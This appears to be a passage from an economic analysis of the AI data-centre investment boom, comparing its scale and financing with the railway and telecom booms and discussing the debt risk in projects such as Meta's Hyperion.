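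Slok warns that investment rising this quickly could fall just as quickly if demand is weaker than expected. The telecom bust led to only a mild recession, but the fall in housing investment was central to a severe one. His comparison may overstate the risk to the United States, because hyperscalers build some of their data centres abroad.

Van Nieuwerburgh gets a larger figure by counting the whole American build-out, including power and sites owned by developers. He estimates that spending will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. In *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, 许 puts the comparable figures at 2.2% for the railways and 1.1% for the internet and fibre boom. Van Nieuwerburgh does not conclude that AI is a bubble, and thinks it is too early to say that it threatens the financial system.

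The financing has become more like that of the telecom boom, when equipment makers lent money to their own customers. Chipmakers and cloud companies now invest in AI developers and guarantee some of the developers' obligations. Borrowing has also increased.

Cash from operations covered 97% of the five hyperscalers' capex in the first nine months of 2026, and that share falls to 83% in 2027 in the recovery model. If AI demand fell, advertising, software and shopping would still bring in cash, so most of these companies could survive a glut that would bankrupt a business with nothing else to sell. That cash would not make the surplus data centres profitable, though, and servers would lose value much faster than fibre cables, which can remain useful for decades while demand catches up.

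Some of the projects built for them have far less protection against losses. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the example of Hyperion, a Meta data centre whose special-purpose vehicle has $27 billion of debt against about $30 billion of assets. A 10% fall in the assets' value would wipe out the owners' investment. Any further loss would fall on the lenders, except for what Meta has to pay under its lease and guarantee.
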